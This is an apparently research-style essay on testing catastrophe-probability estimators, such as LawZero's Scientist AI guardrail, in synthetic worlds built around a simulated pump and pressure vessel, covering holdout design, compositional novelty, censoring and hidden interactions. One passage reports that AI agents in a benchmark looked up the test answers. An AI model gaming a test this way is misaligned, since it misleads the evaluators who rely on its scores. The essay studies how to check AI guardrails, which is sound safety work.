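# Recombined known causes and unseen causes in tests of catastrophe prediction

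## Estimating catastrophes that have never happened, and why synthetic worlds are used to test the estimates

Catastrophe prediction means estimating how likely a very damaging event is over some period, usually as a probability per year. For events that recur, such as floods or house fires, the estimate starts from a record of past events. For events that have never happened, it has to start from an account of how the event could come about, with a probability for each stage. Engineers have done this for nuclear plants and aircraft for decades, using fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the failures that could produce it, and event trees, which work forwards from a first failure to its possible outcomes. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, propose applying these methods to advanced AI. They call for both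 mapping the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each step is. They also note that AI has little history to draw on, and that published attempts to quantify its risks tend to leave out how the probability of one event depends on another.

Some researchers would like an AI system to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. An "estimator" is any model or method that outputs such a probability. A prominent proposal for one is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the system makes predictions, has no goals of its own, and can judge what other AI systems propose to do. Under the method described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the predictor would consider the plausible readings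 of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and reject the action if that probability is above a threshold. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

A guardrail of this kind depends on accurate estimates. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue formally that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They distinguish between the probability an ideal reasoner would reach using the available data and the probability under the true process, which nobody knows. Their argument is about the ideal reasoner. They say their theorems do not settle whether the data contain enough for even that reasoner to recognise the relevant hazards. That question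 is harder to test, because the hazards that matter most may be absent from the data.

### Why a record cannot check the number

Take a plant in which a pump cools a pressure vessel. The pump fails with probability 0.02 a year. Once it has failed, overheating follows with probability 0.1, and the overheated vessel then bursts with probability 0.05. Each link from a cause to an effect is a step (wear makes the pump fail, the failed pump makes the vessel overheat, overheating makes it burst). A sequence of steps that ends in a catastrophe is a chain. The probability of this chain is the product of the three figures:

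0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0001 a year, or one in ten thousand.

Now suppose that nobody knows these figures and that two estimators disagree. One gives the correct annual probability, one in ten thousand, and the other gives one in a million. The plant runs for a century and the chain never occurs. The chance of this is about 99% if the correct estimate holds and about 99.99% if the wrong one does, so a hundred years of operation give almost no reason to prefer either.

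Watching more plants helps less than one might hope. If ten thousand identical plants were watched for a year, the chance of seeing no such burst would still be about 37%. It would take roughly 30,000 plant-years without a burst for the correct figure to look wrong by the usual 5% standard. Many of the catastrophes people worry about would happen to a single civilisation, so there would be no set of identical cases to count. A burst would be informative, but only after the vessel had been destroyed. It would favour the higher of the two estimates over the lower by a factor of a hundred, but it would favour an estimate of one in a hundred even more strongly.

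The difference between the two estimates still matters. Suppose a guardrail blocks any action that brings a risk above one in 20,000 a year. It would block an action that exposes the plant to this chain if it used the correct estimate, but allow the action if it used the other one.

Forecasters usually deal with thin evidence by pooling cases. For example, they take every case they gave a 10% chance and check whether the event happened in about a tenth of them. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, point out that this tests whether probabilities match outcomes across a group, not whether the probability for any single case was right. A forecaster who gives every case the overall average rate passes the test without showing which cases are dangerous. Pooling works even less well for unprecedented catastrophes, because almost none of the pooled events will have happened.

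### Building a world with a right answer

A synthetic world avoids this problem. It is a simulated system whose designer sets its causal rules, and therefore its true probabilities. If the plant is a computer program, then 0.02, 0.1 and 0.05 are settings in the program, and their product, 0.0001, is the true probability of the catastrophe in that world. When the rules are too complex to calculate the probability directly, the designer can run the simulation and count the catastrophes. A hundred million simulated years of the plant would contain about ten thousand, enough to estimate the frequency to within about one percent.

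The estimator receives data from the synthetic world but not the rules that generated it. The tester then compares its estimate with the right answer, without having to wait for a catastrophe.

Dai and colleagues have built synthetic worlds for more ordinary events. In each world, a set of hidden factors determines an outcome, and a short memo in plain English describes only some of those factors, so many hidden states fit the same memo. The exact probability of an outcome, given only the memo, is the total probability of the fitting states that lead to that outcome divided by the total probability of all the fitting states. One memo describes a healthcare company in a shrinking economy, with strong cash flow, limited access to refinancing and three customers who supply 80.7% of its revenue. The probability that this company defaults within a year is 0.123. The researchers showed 16 models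 25 memos with their outcomes, then asked for probabilities on new memos.

The researchers also found that AI agents that looked up the test answers got every recorded outcome right. When the researchers scored the same predictions against the true probabilities, the agents fell short of the best accuracy that the memos allowed, because they had learned the outcomes but not the probabilities behind them. This shortfall would be hard to see without knowing the true probabilities. *ProbabilityBench* is a good precedent for checking probabilities one by one, but its test cases come from the same process as its examples, so none of them is unprecedented.

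Estimates of rare events are also hard to check. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) compares methods for estimating how often a language model would produce some very unlikely output. It uses events whose probability a computer can work out, such as the appearance of a particular token (a word or part of a word), at frequencies as low as one in a billion. Some of these events need several tokens in a set order, which loosely resembles a chain. If the event is instead "a second language model would object to this output", an accurate reference value takes too much computing to be practical. The paper treats how to construct events that are realistic, rare and checkable all at once as a research topic of its own. Events in a simulated plant can be rare and checkable, but they are much less realistic.

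A test world needs rules that determine how often a disaster happens, as well as the ability to simulate one. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) discusses models that can generate footage of a pedestrian stepping into a car's path. Such footage can help train a driving system, but it doesn't show how often pedestrians do this, because the person who requested the scene decided that it would appear.

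*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) reports a small experiment that comes closest to testing Scientist AI's guardrail in such a world. An agent plays a gambling machine with ten arms, and the machine explodes if a single payout goes over a limit. The average payout of each arm depends on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible strings as equally likely and updates after every payout. The experimenters know the string, and so the real chance that each arm sets off an explosion, so they could compare guardrails that estimate this chance with one that "cheats" by using the true figure.

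Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail that averaged over the agent's beliefs prevented every explosion when its threshold was strict. At looser thresholds it often let the machine explode, and the agent generally earned less than it did under the cheating guardrail. Another guardrail used the most pessimistic hypothesis above a plausibility cutoff, which the experimenters could vary. When the cutoff was high, this guardrail usually underestimated the danger of arms whose true chance of an explosion was 0.5. The experimenters could detect this serious error only because they knew the true chance.

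But the experiment makes the agent's task easier in one respect. The true string is always among the 1,024 that the agent considers, and explosions follow the same rule under all of them, so the agent has already considered every way an explosion can happen.

### Mechanisms, training data and holdouts

The standard way to specify a world like the plant is with a structural causal model, which is also the basis of the Scientist AI argument from Bengio and Richardson's group. In this model, each variable has causal parents (the other variables that directly influence it), independent random noise, and a mechanism, which is the rule that computes the variable's value from its parents and noise.

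In the plant, "the vessel bursts" is a variable, and "the vessel is overheated" is its parent. The mechanism might be a rule that draws a random number between 0 and 1 if the vessel is overheated, and bursts the vessel if the number is below 0.05. A step is a link we can observe in action, and its mechanism is the rule that determines how often the effect follows.

A blocked cooling pipe can overheat the vessel, just as a pump failure can, so the plant's history contains bursts in years when the pump ran well. Someone could therefore learn how often overheated vessels burst without ever having seen a burst that began with the pump.

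The training data are the records the estimator learns from. Ten thousand simulated plant-years would contain, on average, 200 pump failures, 20 cases in which a pump failure led to overheating, and one case in which that overheating led to a burst. A holdout is whatever the designer keeps out of those records to test the estimator on later. In ordinary machine learning, the holdout is usually a random sample, and many similar cases remain in the training data. To imitate an unprecedented catastrophe, the designer has to hold out every instance of it.

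### Two ways to withhold the catastrophe

In a known-step holdout, the tester withholds the full sequence of events from the training data but leaves in the individual steps. For example, the training data include pumps that failed, failed pumps that led to overheating, and vessels that burst after overheating for some other reason, but no record has all three steps in a row. The tester then asks for the yearly probability that the pump fails, the vessel overheats as a result, and the vessel bursts.

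The right answer is still 0.0001, and the data contain the numbers needed to calculate it. The hard part is judging whether those numbers can validly be multiplied, which depends on whether a vessel overheated by a dead pump is as likely to burst as one overheated by a blocked pipe. In the base version of the plant, it is. If a failing pump also shook the vessel and weakened its welds, 0.05 would be too low for this chain, and the designer withheld the bursts that could have revealed the error. An effect like this, in which an earlier step changes the probability of a later one, is called an interaction.

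Alternatively, one can withhold a part. In a new-step holdout on the same plant, a chemical reaction destroys the vessel, and that reaction never occurs anywhere in the training data. The world has a mechanism for the reaction and the designer has given it a probability, so a true probability exists just as before. The records, however, hold nothing to count. An estimator that multiplies observed frequencies will put the reaction at zero or leave it out altogether. To do better it needs some other source, such as background knowledge of chemistry, a resemblance between this reaction and something it has observed, or a general allowance for ways of failing that nobody has thought of. (LawZero's argument assumes that future events reuse the mechanisms of past ones, which is a more comfortable assumption for the pump than for the reaction.)

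If failures in the plant don't interact, an estimate of one in a million for the pump chain neglects available information. But the same estimate for the reaction may be the best the data allow, even if it is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

An estimator could also do well on the pump chain and badly on the reaction. It would then help guard against some real catastrophes but give false reassurance about others. To tell which are which, we would need to know whether each catastrophe would be a new sequence of steps that people have already observed or would require a step that nobody has ever seen.

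## Deciding what counts as a causal step and when a step is new

Before withholding anything, the designer has to list the causal steps that make up the world. Whether a catastrophe is a new chain of known steps or needs a new step depends on that list. For example, the records will contain no case of "a reaction destroys the vessel" if the designer lists it as a single step, but they may contain cases of all the smaller steps that make up the reaction.

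Researchers who study compositional generalisation (the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts) have faced the same choice with sentences, images and simulated robots. Their definitions apply to the plant with some changes.

### Atoms and compounds

The usual terms come from *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019), which calls the elementary parts of an example "atoms" and the ways of combining them "compounds". For a system trained on the questions "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", the question "Who produced Inception?" is a new compound of familiar atoms. In the plant, the steps are the atoms and the chain from pump to burst is a compound.

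Keysers and colleagues set two principles for dividing data into a training set and a test set. All the atoms in the test set should also appear in training, at frequencies as similar as possible. The compounds should differ as much as possible. One formula measures both:

divergence = 1 − Σ pₖ^α × qₖ^(1−α)

Here pₖ is the share of type k among the atoms (or compounds) in training, qₖ is its share in the test set, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The divergence is 0 if the two sets have the same shares and 1 if they have no types in common. For atoms, α is 0.5, which treats the two sets alike. For compounds, α is 0.1, so the divergence depends mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all.

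Suppose a test set consists of one compound, which makes up a thousandth of the compounds in training. With α at 0.5, the divergence is 1 − 0.001^0.5, or about 0.97, almost as high as if training had never contained the compound. With α at 0.1, it is 1 − 0.001^0.1, or about 0.50, so a few leaked examples halve the measured novelty. That sensitivity seems right for a test on unprecedented events.

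The rule for atoms fits catastrophes less well. Keysers and colleagues accept a split only if the atom divergence is at most 0.02. Suppose ten thousand simulated plant-years contain 200 pump failures, 20 cases of overheating caused by a failed pump, and 20 bursts that each followed a blocked pipe. The withheld chain contains each of these steps once. The atom divergence is then about 0.14, seven times the limit, because pump failures are common in training and bursts are rare. Most catastrophes will exceed the limit for the same reason.

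*Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (Shaw, Chang and colleagues, 2020) uses a looser rule, which requires only that every atom occur at least once in training. Its list of atoms is also different. Keysers and colleagues had used the rules that generate both a question and its translation into a database language. Shaw and colleagues wanted to use questions written by people, which no set of rules had generated, so they took their atoms from the database language alone. Both lists are reasonable, but an example can be new under one and not under the other. For a known-step holdout, the looser rule is the better starting point, though a single occurrence in training is a poor basis for estimating a probability.

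Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, require that the test combinations be absent from training but that their parts be present. They also require training to include the composition rules, which are ways of joining parts, such as "do this, then that".

In the pump chain, each step leads to the next. Suppose another vessel bursts only if it overheats while its relief valve is stuck. If no training record shows an outcome that requires two conditions at once, this chain has a new composition rule, even though overheating and stuck valves both appear in the records. I would not count it as a known-step holdout. The designer should therefore list the ways steps combine as well as the steps themselves.

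### When the training data cover a step

Many steps involve a quantity, such as how far the vessel's temperature rises above its limit, so knowing that the step occurred in training is not enough to decide whether it is new in the test. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) says that training has "compositional support" for a test if each component takes the same values in both, even if the combinations differ. For a test on a single catastrophe, it would be enough for the training values to include the test values. If training lacks some of the test values, the problem is no longer compositional. It becomes interpolation if the missing values lie between training values and extrapolation if they lie beyond them.

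One test of this used a model that draws two overlapping shapes. Leaving a band of horizontal positions out of the training data for one shape lowered the model's overall score only from about 0.95 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect, but the errors were concentrated exactly in that band. An average over many test cases can hide this sort of failure, and a catastrophe may well fall in such a gap in the training data.

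Values can also be present without being informative. If one shape always covers most of the other, the hidden shape is in every picture but never fully visible. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore require "sufficient support", which roughly means that the training data show every part of each component somewhere. The plant could have the same problem. If a safety system shut the plant down within a minute of any overheating, the records might contain hundreds of overheated vessels and still show very little about how often such vessels burst. The designer should count only the cases in which the effect had a chance to follow.

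For a practical way to check coverage, see Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*. They test world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action, on familiar states and actions in unfamiliar combinations. A model that has learned from footage of an agent pushing a T-shaped block, for example, has to predict what happens when the agent steers around the block. For each factor, such as the agent's position or the block's angle, they run three checks:

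- At least 99% of the test values lie between the lowest and highest training values. (They skip this check for angles that wrap around.)
- At least 95% of the test points are no further from the training average than 99% of the training points are, after adjusting for how the data spread.
- At least 95% of the test points lie where the training data are at least as dense as they are around all but the sparsest 1% of training points.

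All of their tasks pass the checks. The tolerances make sense for a benchmark with hundreds of episodes, but in a catastrophe test the one event that matters could be in the 5% that the checks let through, so the checks should apply to every step of the withheld chain.

Checking factors one at a time can also miss a physical situation that has never occurred, as one of their own tasks shows. In Cube-Diagonal, a robot picks up a cube by its opposite edges, though in training it always gripped the parallel faces. Every factor passes the checks, yet Nam and colleagues describe the task as introducing a "novel contact regime".

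Their theoretical discussion suggests a better check, which is to look at each mechanism's inputs together. Suppose the burst mechanism depends on temperature and wall thickness. Training might contain very hot vessels with thick walls and slightly hot vessels with thin walls. A very hot vessel with thin walls is within the training range on both factors, but that pair of inputs never appeared in training. A new paint colour would not matter, because colour isn't an input to the mechanism. The designer of a synthetic world can make this check exactly because they wrote the mechanisms.

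### One reaction on two lists

Suppose the reaction that never occurs in the plant's training data is between a new cleaning fluid and the mineral scale inside the vessel. The fluid dissolves the scale, the scale gives off gas, and the pressure of the gas destroys the vessel.

In a list of plant events, this is one step with a count of zero, which makes the test a new-step holdout. But the designer could instead list chemical properties and their effects:

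- the fluid is an acid and the scale is a carbonate
- acids acting on carbonates release gas
- gas released in a sealed vessel raises the pressure
- the vessel bursts above a certain pressure.

If the training data include laboratory records of other acids acting on other carbonates, analyses of the fluid and the scale, and pressure tests on similar vessels, then every entry on this list has been observed. The same event now counts as a recombination, and the test as a known-step holdout, although the world and the true probability are unchanged.

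The finer list helps only if those observations exist. If there is no record of an acid acting on a carbonate, a step is still missing, but it is now "acids acting on carbonates release gas" instead of "a reaction destroys the vessel".

A designer choosing causal steps can borrow criteria from earlier work. Keysers and colleagues wanted as few rules as possible, with each rule behaving the same wherever it applies. *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) builds puzzles from 28 operations on coloured objects in a grid. It requires that each operation can combine with all the others and that none is equivalent to a combination of others.

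The ban on equivalents also works well for causal steps. A list that contains "a failed pump stops the flow" and "stopped flow overheats the vessel" should not also contain "a failed pump overheats the vessel", or the same event would count twice. But causal steps cannot be combined freely, because one step can follow another only if the earlier one produces the later one's cause. A step may also behave differently depending on what came before it (an interaction), so the designer has to check for this.

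### Four cases

With a list in place, a withheld catastrophe can differ from the training data in four ways.

| Case | Example in the plant | How to label it |
|---|---|---|
| Known steps in a new sequence | The pump fails, the vessel overheats and then bursts. Training contains each step, but never the whole chain. | Known-step holdout |
| Known step in a new place | A storage tank overheats and bursts. In training, only the main vessel does so. | Separate label: new place |
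| Known step beyond its observed range | The vessel gets 150 °C too hot. In training, the excess never goes above 60 °C. | Separate label: range extrapolation |
| Absent step | The cleaning fluid reacts with the scale. Training contains nothing of the kind. | New-step holdout |

The designer can easily mislabel the storage tank and the 150 °C vessel as known-step holdouts. One line of the program may determine whether any overheated container bursts, at any temperature, so neither case looks new to someone who knows the code. The estimator doesn't have the code, so it has to guess that the tank behaves like the vessel, or that the pattern below 60 °C continues to 150 °C.

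That second guess can be badly wrong. Suppose the training data show a burst probability of 2% at 20 °C over the limit, 5% at 40 °C and 8% at 60 °C. A straight line through these points gives about 22% at 150 °C. But if the steel softens at 100 °C, the vessel might almost always burst at 150 °C. The training data would look the same in either case, so multiplying observed frequencies can't show which estimate is right.

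The opposite mistake comes from everyday language. People call a record-breaking event unprecedented, which makes it sound like an absent step, even when a familiar mechanism produced it at greater strength. (A storm stronger than any on record is range extrapolation, while a storm of ordinary strength in an ocean basin that has never had one is a known step in a new place.)

Existing benchmarks draw some of these distinctions. *COGS* (2020), a test of sentence interpretation, gives models familiar words in new grammatical roles, such as a noun that appears only as a subject in training but as an object in the test. It counts this as compositional generalisation, but it is closer to the storage tank example than to the pump chain. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) separates the two in a set of simple games. Some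 tests combine characters that never appeared together in training, and others give a character a role it never had.

Some studies test a greater range separately from new combinations. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates mathematics problems that combine two skills from problems that need one skill at greater complexity, such as counting the rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after training on an eight-sided one. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues test new sequences of operations separately from larger grids and larger objects. *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction with simulated moving objects.

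Moving a step to a new place in the chain can also leave the answer unchanged. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to apply two operations to a string of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. In one experiment, they trained the models on one order and tested them on the reverse. The models always wrote out the wrong intermediate steps but always gave the right final string, because these two operations produce the same result in either order. Scoring only the answers would have suggested that the models could handle steps in new places. A catastrophe test needs a chain in which the place of the step changes the probability, or at least could.

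### Filling in a step table

The designer should fix the list of steps before training the estimator. Otherwise, people may be tempted to change the list to suit the result. They could merge several familiar steps into one "new" step after a good estimate and claim that the estimator had predicted something unprecedented. They could also excuse a bad estimate by splitting a familiar step until some part of it was missing from the training data.

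The next job is to go through the training data and record how often each step occurred, over what range and in what contexts. For the plant, the table might look like this:

| Step | Times in training | Range | Contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear makes the pump fail | 200 | Pumps up to 15 years old | Normal operation |
| The failed pump overheats the vessel | 20 | 10–60 °C over the limit | Main vessel |
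| Overheating bursts the vessel | 20 | 10–60 °C over the limit | Main vessel, after a blocked pipe |
| Cleaning fluid reacts with scale | 0 | None | None |

The counts limit how accurate an estimate can be. An event that occurred 20 times gives a frequency with a typical error of about 22%, and one that occurred 200 times gives about 7%. Multiplying the frequencies of the three steps in the pump chain would give an answer that is typically off by about a third, even if the estimator made no mistakes. In *COGS*, raising the number of training examples of a word from one to 100 significantly improved all three models' performance on words in new roles, which is some evidence that counts matter for real models too.

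The column for contexts records what came before each step. One reason to track this is the conjecture in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard* (2022) that a test item is hard mainly when it contains a small connected piece, of two to four elements, that never appears in training. In the pump chain, training shows wear leading to a failed pump and then to overheating, but not a failed pump leading to overheating and then to a burst. If the conjecture holds for causal chains, the difficulty lies at that one join, and a longer chain with several unseen joins would be harder.

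Software engineers keep similar tables. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) describes combinatorial coverage, the share of valid combinations of values that appear in a dataset. If the vessel could overheat in five ways and each could end in four ways, there would be 20 pairs. A training set with 19 of them would have 95% coverage, and the missing pair could serve as the holdout. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) uses a version that compares the combinations in two datasets, which a designer would want to do for training and test data. Coverage shows only whether a combination is present, so the table also needs to show how often each one appears.

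It should also record the length of the longest chain in training. Fu and Liu's models averaged between 79% and 84% on the test sets that Keysers and colleagues built for maximum compound divergence, where systems in 2019 scored below 20%. The same models scored only between 12% and 23% on another benchmark, whose tests require longer outputs than any in training. Testing a model on ten-step chains after training it on three-step chains therefore partly measures whether it can handle longer chains, even if every step is familiar.

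Finally, the designer labels the test by looking up every step of the withheld chain. If any step has a count of zero, the test is a new-step holdout. If every step has occurred, with its inputs in range, in the same part of the plant and with familiar kinds of join, it is a known-step holdout. Anything else gets a label for range, place or type of join, and the tester reports its score separately. One chain can have several of these labels. It is also useful to record how many of its steps are absent. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, separate tests in which some operations are unseen from tests in which all are.

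### Is everything a recombination?

One could object that the distinction is arbitrary. Every event in the plant consists of physical atoms moving according to the same laws that govern everything in the training data, so at a fine enough level of description nothing is new and there are no new-step holdouts.

At the other extreme, a designer could enter each whole chain as a single step. Every unseen chain would then count as an absent step, and there would be no known-step holdouts. So the labels would mean nothing if the designer could pick any level of detail. Wiedemer and colleagues similarly note that a process can be broken into parts in more than one way, and that one trivial breakdown leaves the parts as they are and puts the entire process into the rule that combines them.

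I think causal steps should be listed at the level of detail at which the estimator had data. A list is at that level if someone with only the training data could find a count for each entry. An estimator trained on logs with entries such as "pump failed" and "vessel overheated" has no records of molecules, so it has no molecular frequencies to work with, even though the reaction follows from the behaviour of molecules. If the estimator also received the laboratory records, the finer list would be the right one.

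This makes novelty relative to the estimator. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) separates novelty in the world, in what an agent can observe, and in the agent's own state. In the plant example, the reaction might have happened somewhere without anyone recording it, or someone might have recorded it in a log that the estimator never received. In both cases it is new to the estimator but not to the world. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) points out that if novelty depends on experience, two agents face the same novelty only if their earlier experience was identical. Comparing two estimators therefore requires the same training data for both, or a separate step table for each.

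The answer is less clear for language models, because their training data describe the world at many levels at once. A model trained on chemistry textbooks can use the fact that acids release gas from carbonates, even if the plant's records never mention it. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) found that replacing words in several tests of compositional generalisation with words absent from pretraining sharply lowered the scores of pretrained models but did not affect models without pretraining. Part of the pretrained models' apparent skill at recombining therefore came from earlier exposure to the words.

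A designer can deal with this by training the estimator from scratch, as Zhao and colleagues did in their main experiments, or by inventing a chemistry whose rules are not in any textbook. Renaming real substances would not be enough, because a model could still recognise an ordinary acid by its behaviour.

An estimator may also fail to use the data it has at some level. Kang and colleagues found that their video models tended to copy the closest training example, matching first by colour, then by size, speed and shape. An estimator like that might compare an overheated vessel with others of the same colour, even if the records contain every temperature. The label on the holdout would still be correct, because it describes the data.

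## Withholding a chain whose steps have all been observed

To turn the pump chain into a known-step holdout, the designer has to remove the sequence from the training data but keep its steps. Deleting every run in which the sequence occurred ruins the test.

### Choosing the chain and computing the answer

The chain's last step must also occur after a different sequence of steps, as when a blocked pipe bursts. Otherwise, withholding the chain would also withhold every burst, and the test would become a new-step holdout.

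Suppose the designer simulates 10 million plant-years. On average these contain 200,000 pump failures, 20,000 overheatings after a pump failure, and 1,000 bursts after those overheatings. Blocked pipes cause another 400,000 overheatings, of which 20,000 end in a burst. Either way, 5% of overheatings end in a burst.

The right answer is still the product of the step probabilities, 0.0001 a year. The designer can check this against the full simulation before removing anything. A count of 1,000 bursts in 10 million simulated years gives the same figure, with a typical counting error of about 3%. The check is worth making even when the formula looks obvious, because the program may contain a rule that the formula leaves out.

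The designer should count the steps again after the removal, since removing the sequence can take some of the steps with it.

### Why deleting the catastrophes is a mistake

Suppose the designer deletes the 1,000 runs in which a pump failure led to a burst. The training data then contain 19,000 vessels that overheated after a pump failure, none of which burst. If the burst rate were 5%, the chance of this would be less than one in 10^400. A sound estimator would therefore put the burst rate after these overheatings at zero, or at most about one in 6,300 by the usual 95% standard. Even that upper limit puts the probability of the whole chain below one in 3 million a year, which is over 300 times too low.

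The estimator has reasoned correctly from false data. Worse, an estimator that reasons badly would score better on this test. If it ignored the cause of the overheating, it would pool all 419,000 cases and find a burst rate of 4.8%. Its estimate for the chain would then be about 0.00009, which is nearly right.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Learning of Survival Analysis Models Under Outcome-Dependent Truncation and Censoring*, distinguish two ways of hiding an outcome. Truncation removes a record entirely, while censoring keeps the record but cuts it short. Truncation biases estimates when it depends on the outcome. In their example, a study of heart transplants starts three years after the operations and can enrol only patients who are still alive. A standard model fitted to these patients substantially overestimates how long some transplants will last.

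The designer can fix this by censoring the pump failures instead, stopping every such record when overheating begins, whatever came next. The 1,000 runs that ended in a burst then look the same as the 19,000 that did not, because their records all stop at the same stage. Zilberstein and colleagues give the standard assumption behind censoring, that the cut-off is independent of the event time given the recorded characteristics. A rule that cuts every record at the same point, before it is determined whether the vessel will burst, meets this assumption. The only remaining evidence about how often overheated vessels burst comes from the blocked pipes, and it gives the correct 5%.

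The outcome can still leak back in:

- The log should say "observation ended". If it simply stops, an estimator may take the silence to mean that the vessel survived.
- If the same plants run for many years, a plant that reappears the next year evidently did not burst. The designer has to drop the later years of every plant whose record was stopped.
- Yearly totals of bursts, or bills for new vessels, can give away what the individual records hide.
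- A pump failure and a blocked pipe may occur together. Those records need stopping as well.

One way to look for information leaks is to generate training data from two plants that differ only in what happens after the cut, for example with burst rates of 5% and 40%. If anything in the records distinguishes the two plants, there is a leak.

Another possible repair is to keep the deletion and tell the estimator about it. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that a model can recover the right coefficients from truncated data if it is given the truncation rule and the baseline risk, which might come from a large disease registry. But telling an estimator that someone deleted all the bursts after pump failures would suggest that such bursts had occurred.

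Something like the deletion error can also arise without any deletion. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) examines models that generate video of what a car will encounter next. Their training footage includes risky moments, but almost all end safely, partly because the drivers react in time. The researchers tested two existing models on 100 real accidents, starting the generated video between about 2 and 0.5 seconds before impact. The models often generated a future with no collision.

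The researchers' own model anticipated collisions better, with few false alarms, after training on accident videos as well as routine driving. The designer of a holdout can't use this fix, because it puts the catastrophe back into the training data. Training this way may be good for teaching a model what a crash looks like, but it misrepresents how often crashes happen, because about half of the new model's training samples came from the accident dataset.

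### When the step probabilities can be multiplied

The rules of probability give the exact probability of the chain as

P(pump fails) × P(overheats | pump failed) × P(bursts | pump failed and vessel overheated),

where the vertical bar means "given that". The stopped records supply the first two factors but not the last. In its place, the estimator has to use the burst rate of vessels that a blocked pipe overheated. This substitution is valid under two conditions:

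1. Each step depends only on the state just before it. Once a vessel has overheated, the cause of the overheating makes no difference to what follows.
2. Each step behaves the same in the new sequence as in the sequences the estimator has seen.

Saengkyongam and Silva (2020) explain in *Learning Joint Nonlinear Effects from Single-variable Interventions* that changing one mechanism in a structural causal model leaves the others unchanged, which supports the second condition. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Concept Modulation Models* that when several interventions each replace a different mechanism, their effects on the logarithm of the probability add up. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying, so this result generalizes the rule for the pump chain.

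The first condition depends on how fully the records describe the state. Suppose that blocked pipes leave vessels at various temperatures, and that failed pumps always leave them 60 °C over the limit, where 8% burst. The average burst rate after a blocked pipe is still 5%, so multiplying the averages gives 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0001, but the right answer is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.00016. If the stopped records include the temperature, an estimator can instead use the burst rate of the blocked-pipe vessels that were equally hot. The multiplication is then valid again, because "60 °C over the limit" describes the state more precisely than "overheated".

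A hidden common cause is harder to deal with. Suppose half of the plants are well maintained. Their pumps fail in 1% of years, and 2% of their overheated vessels burst. In the other half the figures are 3% and 8%. Pipes block equally often everywhere. The average rates are still 2% and 5%, but the pump failures are concentrated in the plants with the weaker vessels. The true probability of the chain, averaged over all the plants, is

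0.1 × (0.01 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.08) / 2 = 0.00013 a year.

The product of the averages is about a quarter too low, even though pump failures do not weaken a vessel. Maintenance records would let an estimator multiply separately for each group, but without them it cannot detect the error.

### When the pump also runs the emergency cooling

Now suppose that pump failure also disables the emergency cooling. An overheated vessel bursts 5% of the time after a blocked pipe, when the emergency cooling still works, but 40% of the time after a pump failure. The probability of the chain is then 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0008 a year, eight times the product of the separately observed rates.

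Separate data on the steps cannot reveal this interaction. The burst rate in the blocked-pipe records is still 5%, and the pump-failure records stop before any vessel can burst. Without a mention of the emergency cooling, the training data look just like those from the base plant, however many years the designer simulates, so an estimator must give the same answer for both plants. That answer will be wrong by a factor of at least 2.8 (the square root of eight) for one of them.

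One could argue that such a test contains an absent step and so doesn't belong among the known-step holdouts. The burst now depends on both the temperature and the emergency cooling, and no training record shows what happens to a hot vessel without cooling. But the pump failure, the overheating and the burst have all occurred in training. Failures that disable the safeguard against the next failure are also a common worry in real systems, and a test without them would mostly measure whether an estimator can multiply the probabilities of the steps.

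The answer depends on what else the records contain. Suppose they show that 40% of vessels burst when a pipe blocked while the emergency cooling was off for repairs, and that the stopped records show the cooling going off together with the pump. Then the data contain everything needed to reach 0.0008. This is an ordinary known-step holdout, and a good one, because the estimator has to work out which of two burst rates applies.

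If the records contain no evidence that the steps interact, the test still belongs to this design, because the designer withheld a combination of steps that have all been observed. But it should be labeled separately, for example as "unseen interaction", and scored separately. An estimator that answers 0.0001 has combined the evidence correctly. To do better, it would need outside knowledge, such as the fact that engineers sometimes run two cooling systems from one pump.

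### What theory says about unseen combinations

The difficulty with interactions is a general one. Sevi and Laulainen (2026), in *Stable but Hidden*, study it in materials science, where researchers may have measured materials containing element A and materials containing element B but none containing both. Let g be a formula that fits all the existing measurements, and let x_A and x_B be the amounts of the two elements. Then the formula

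g + λ × x_A × x_B

fits them equally well for any value of λ, because x_A × x_B is zero whenever either element is absent. The measurements say nothing about λ, and more of the same would not help. Sevi and Laulainen prove that this holds even for a learner that already knows g exactly.

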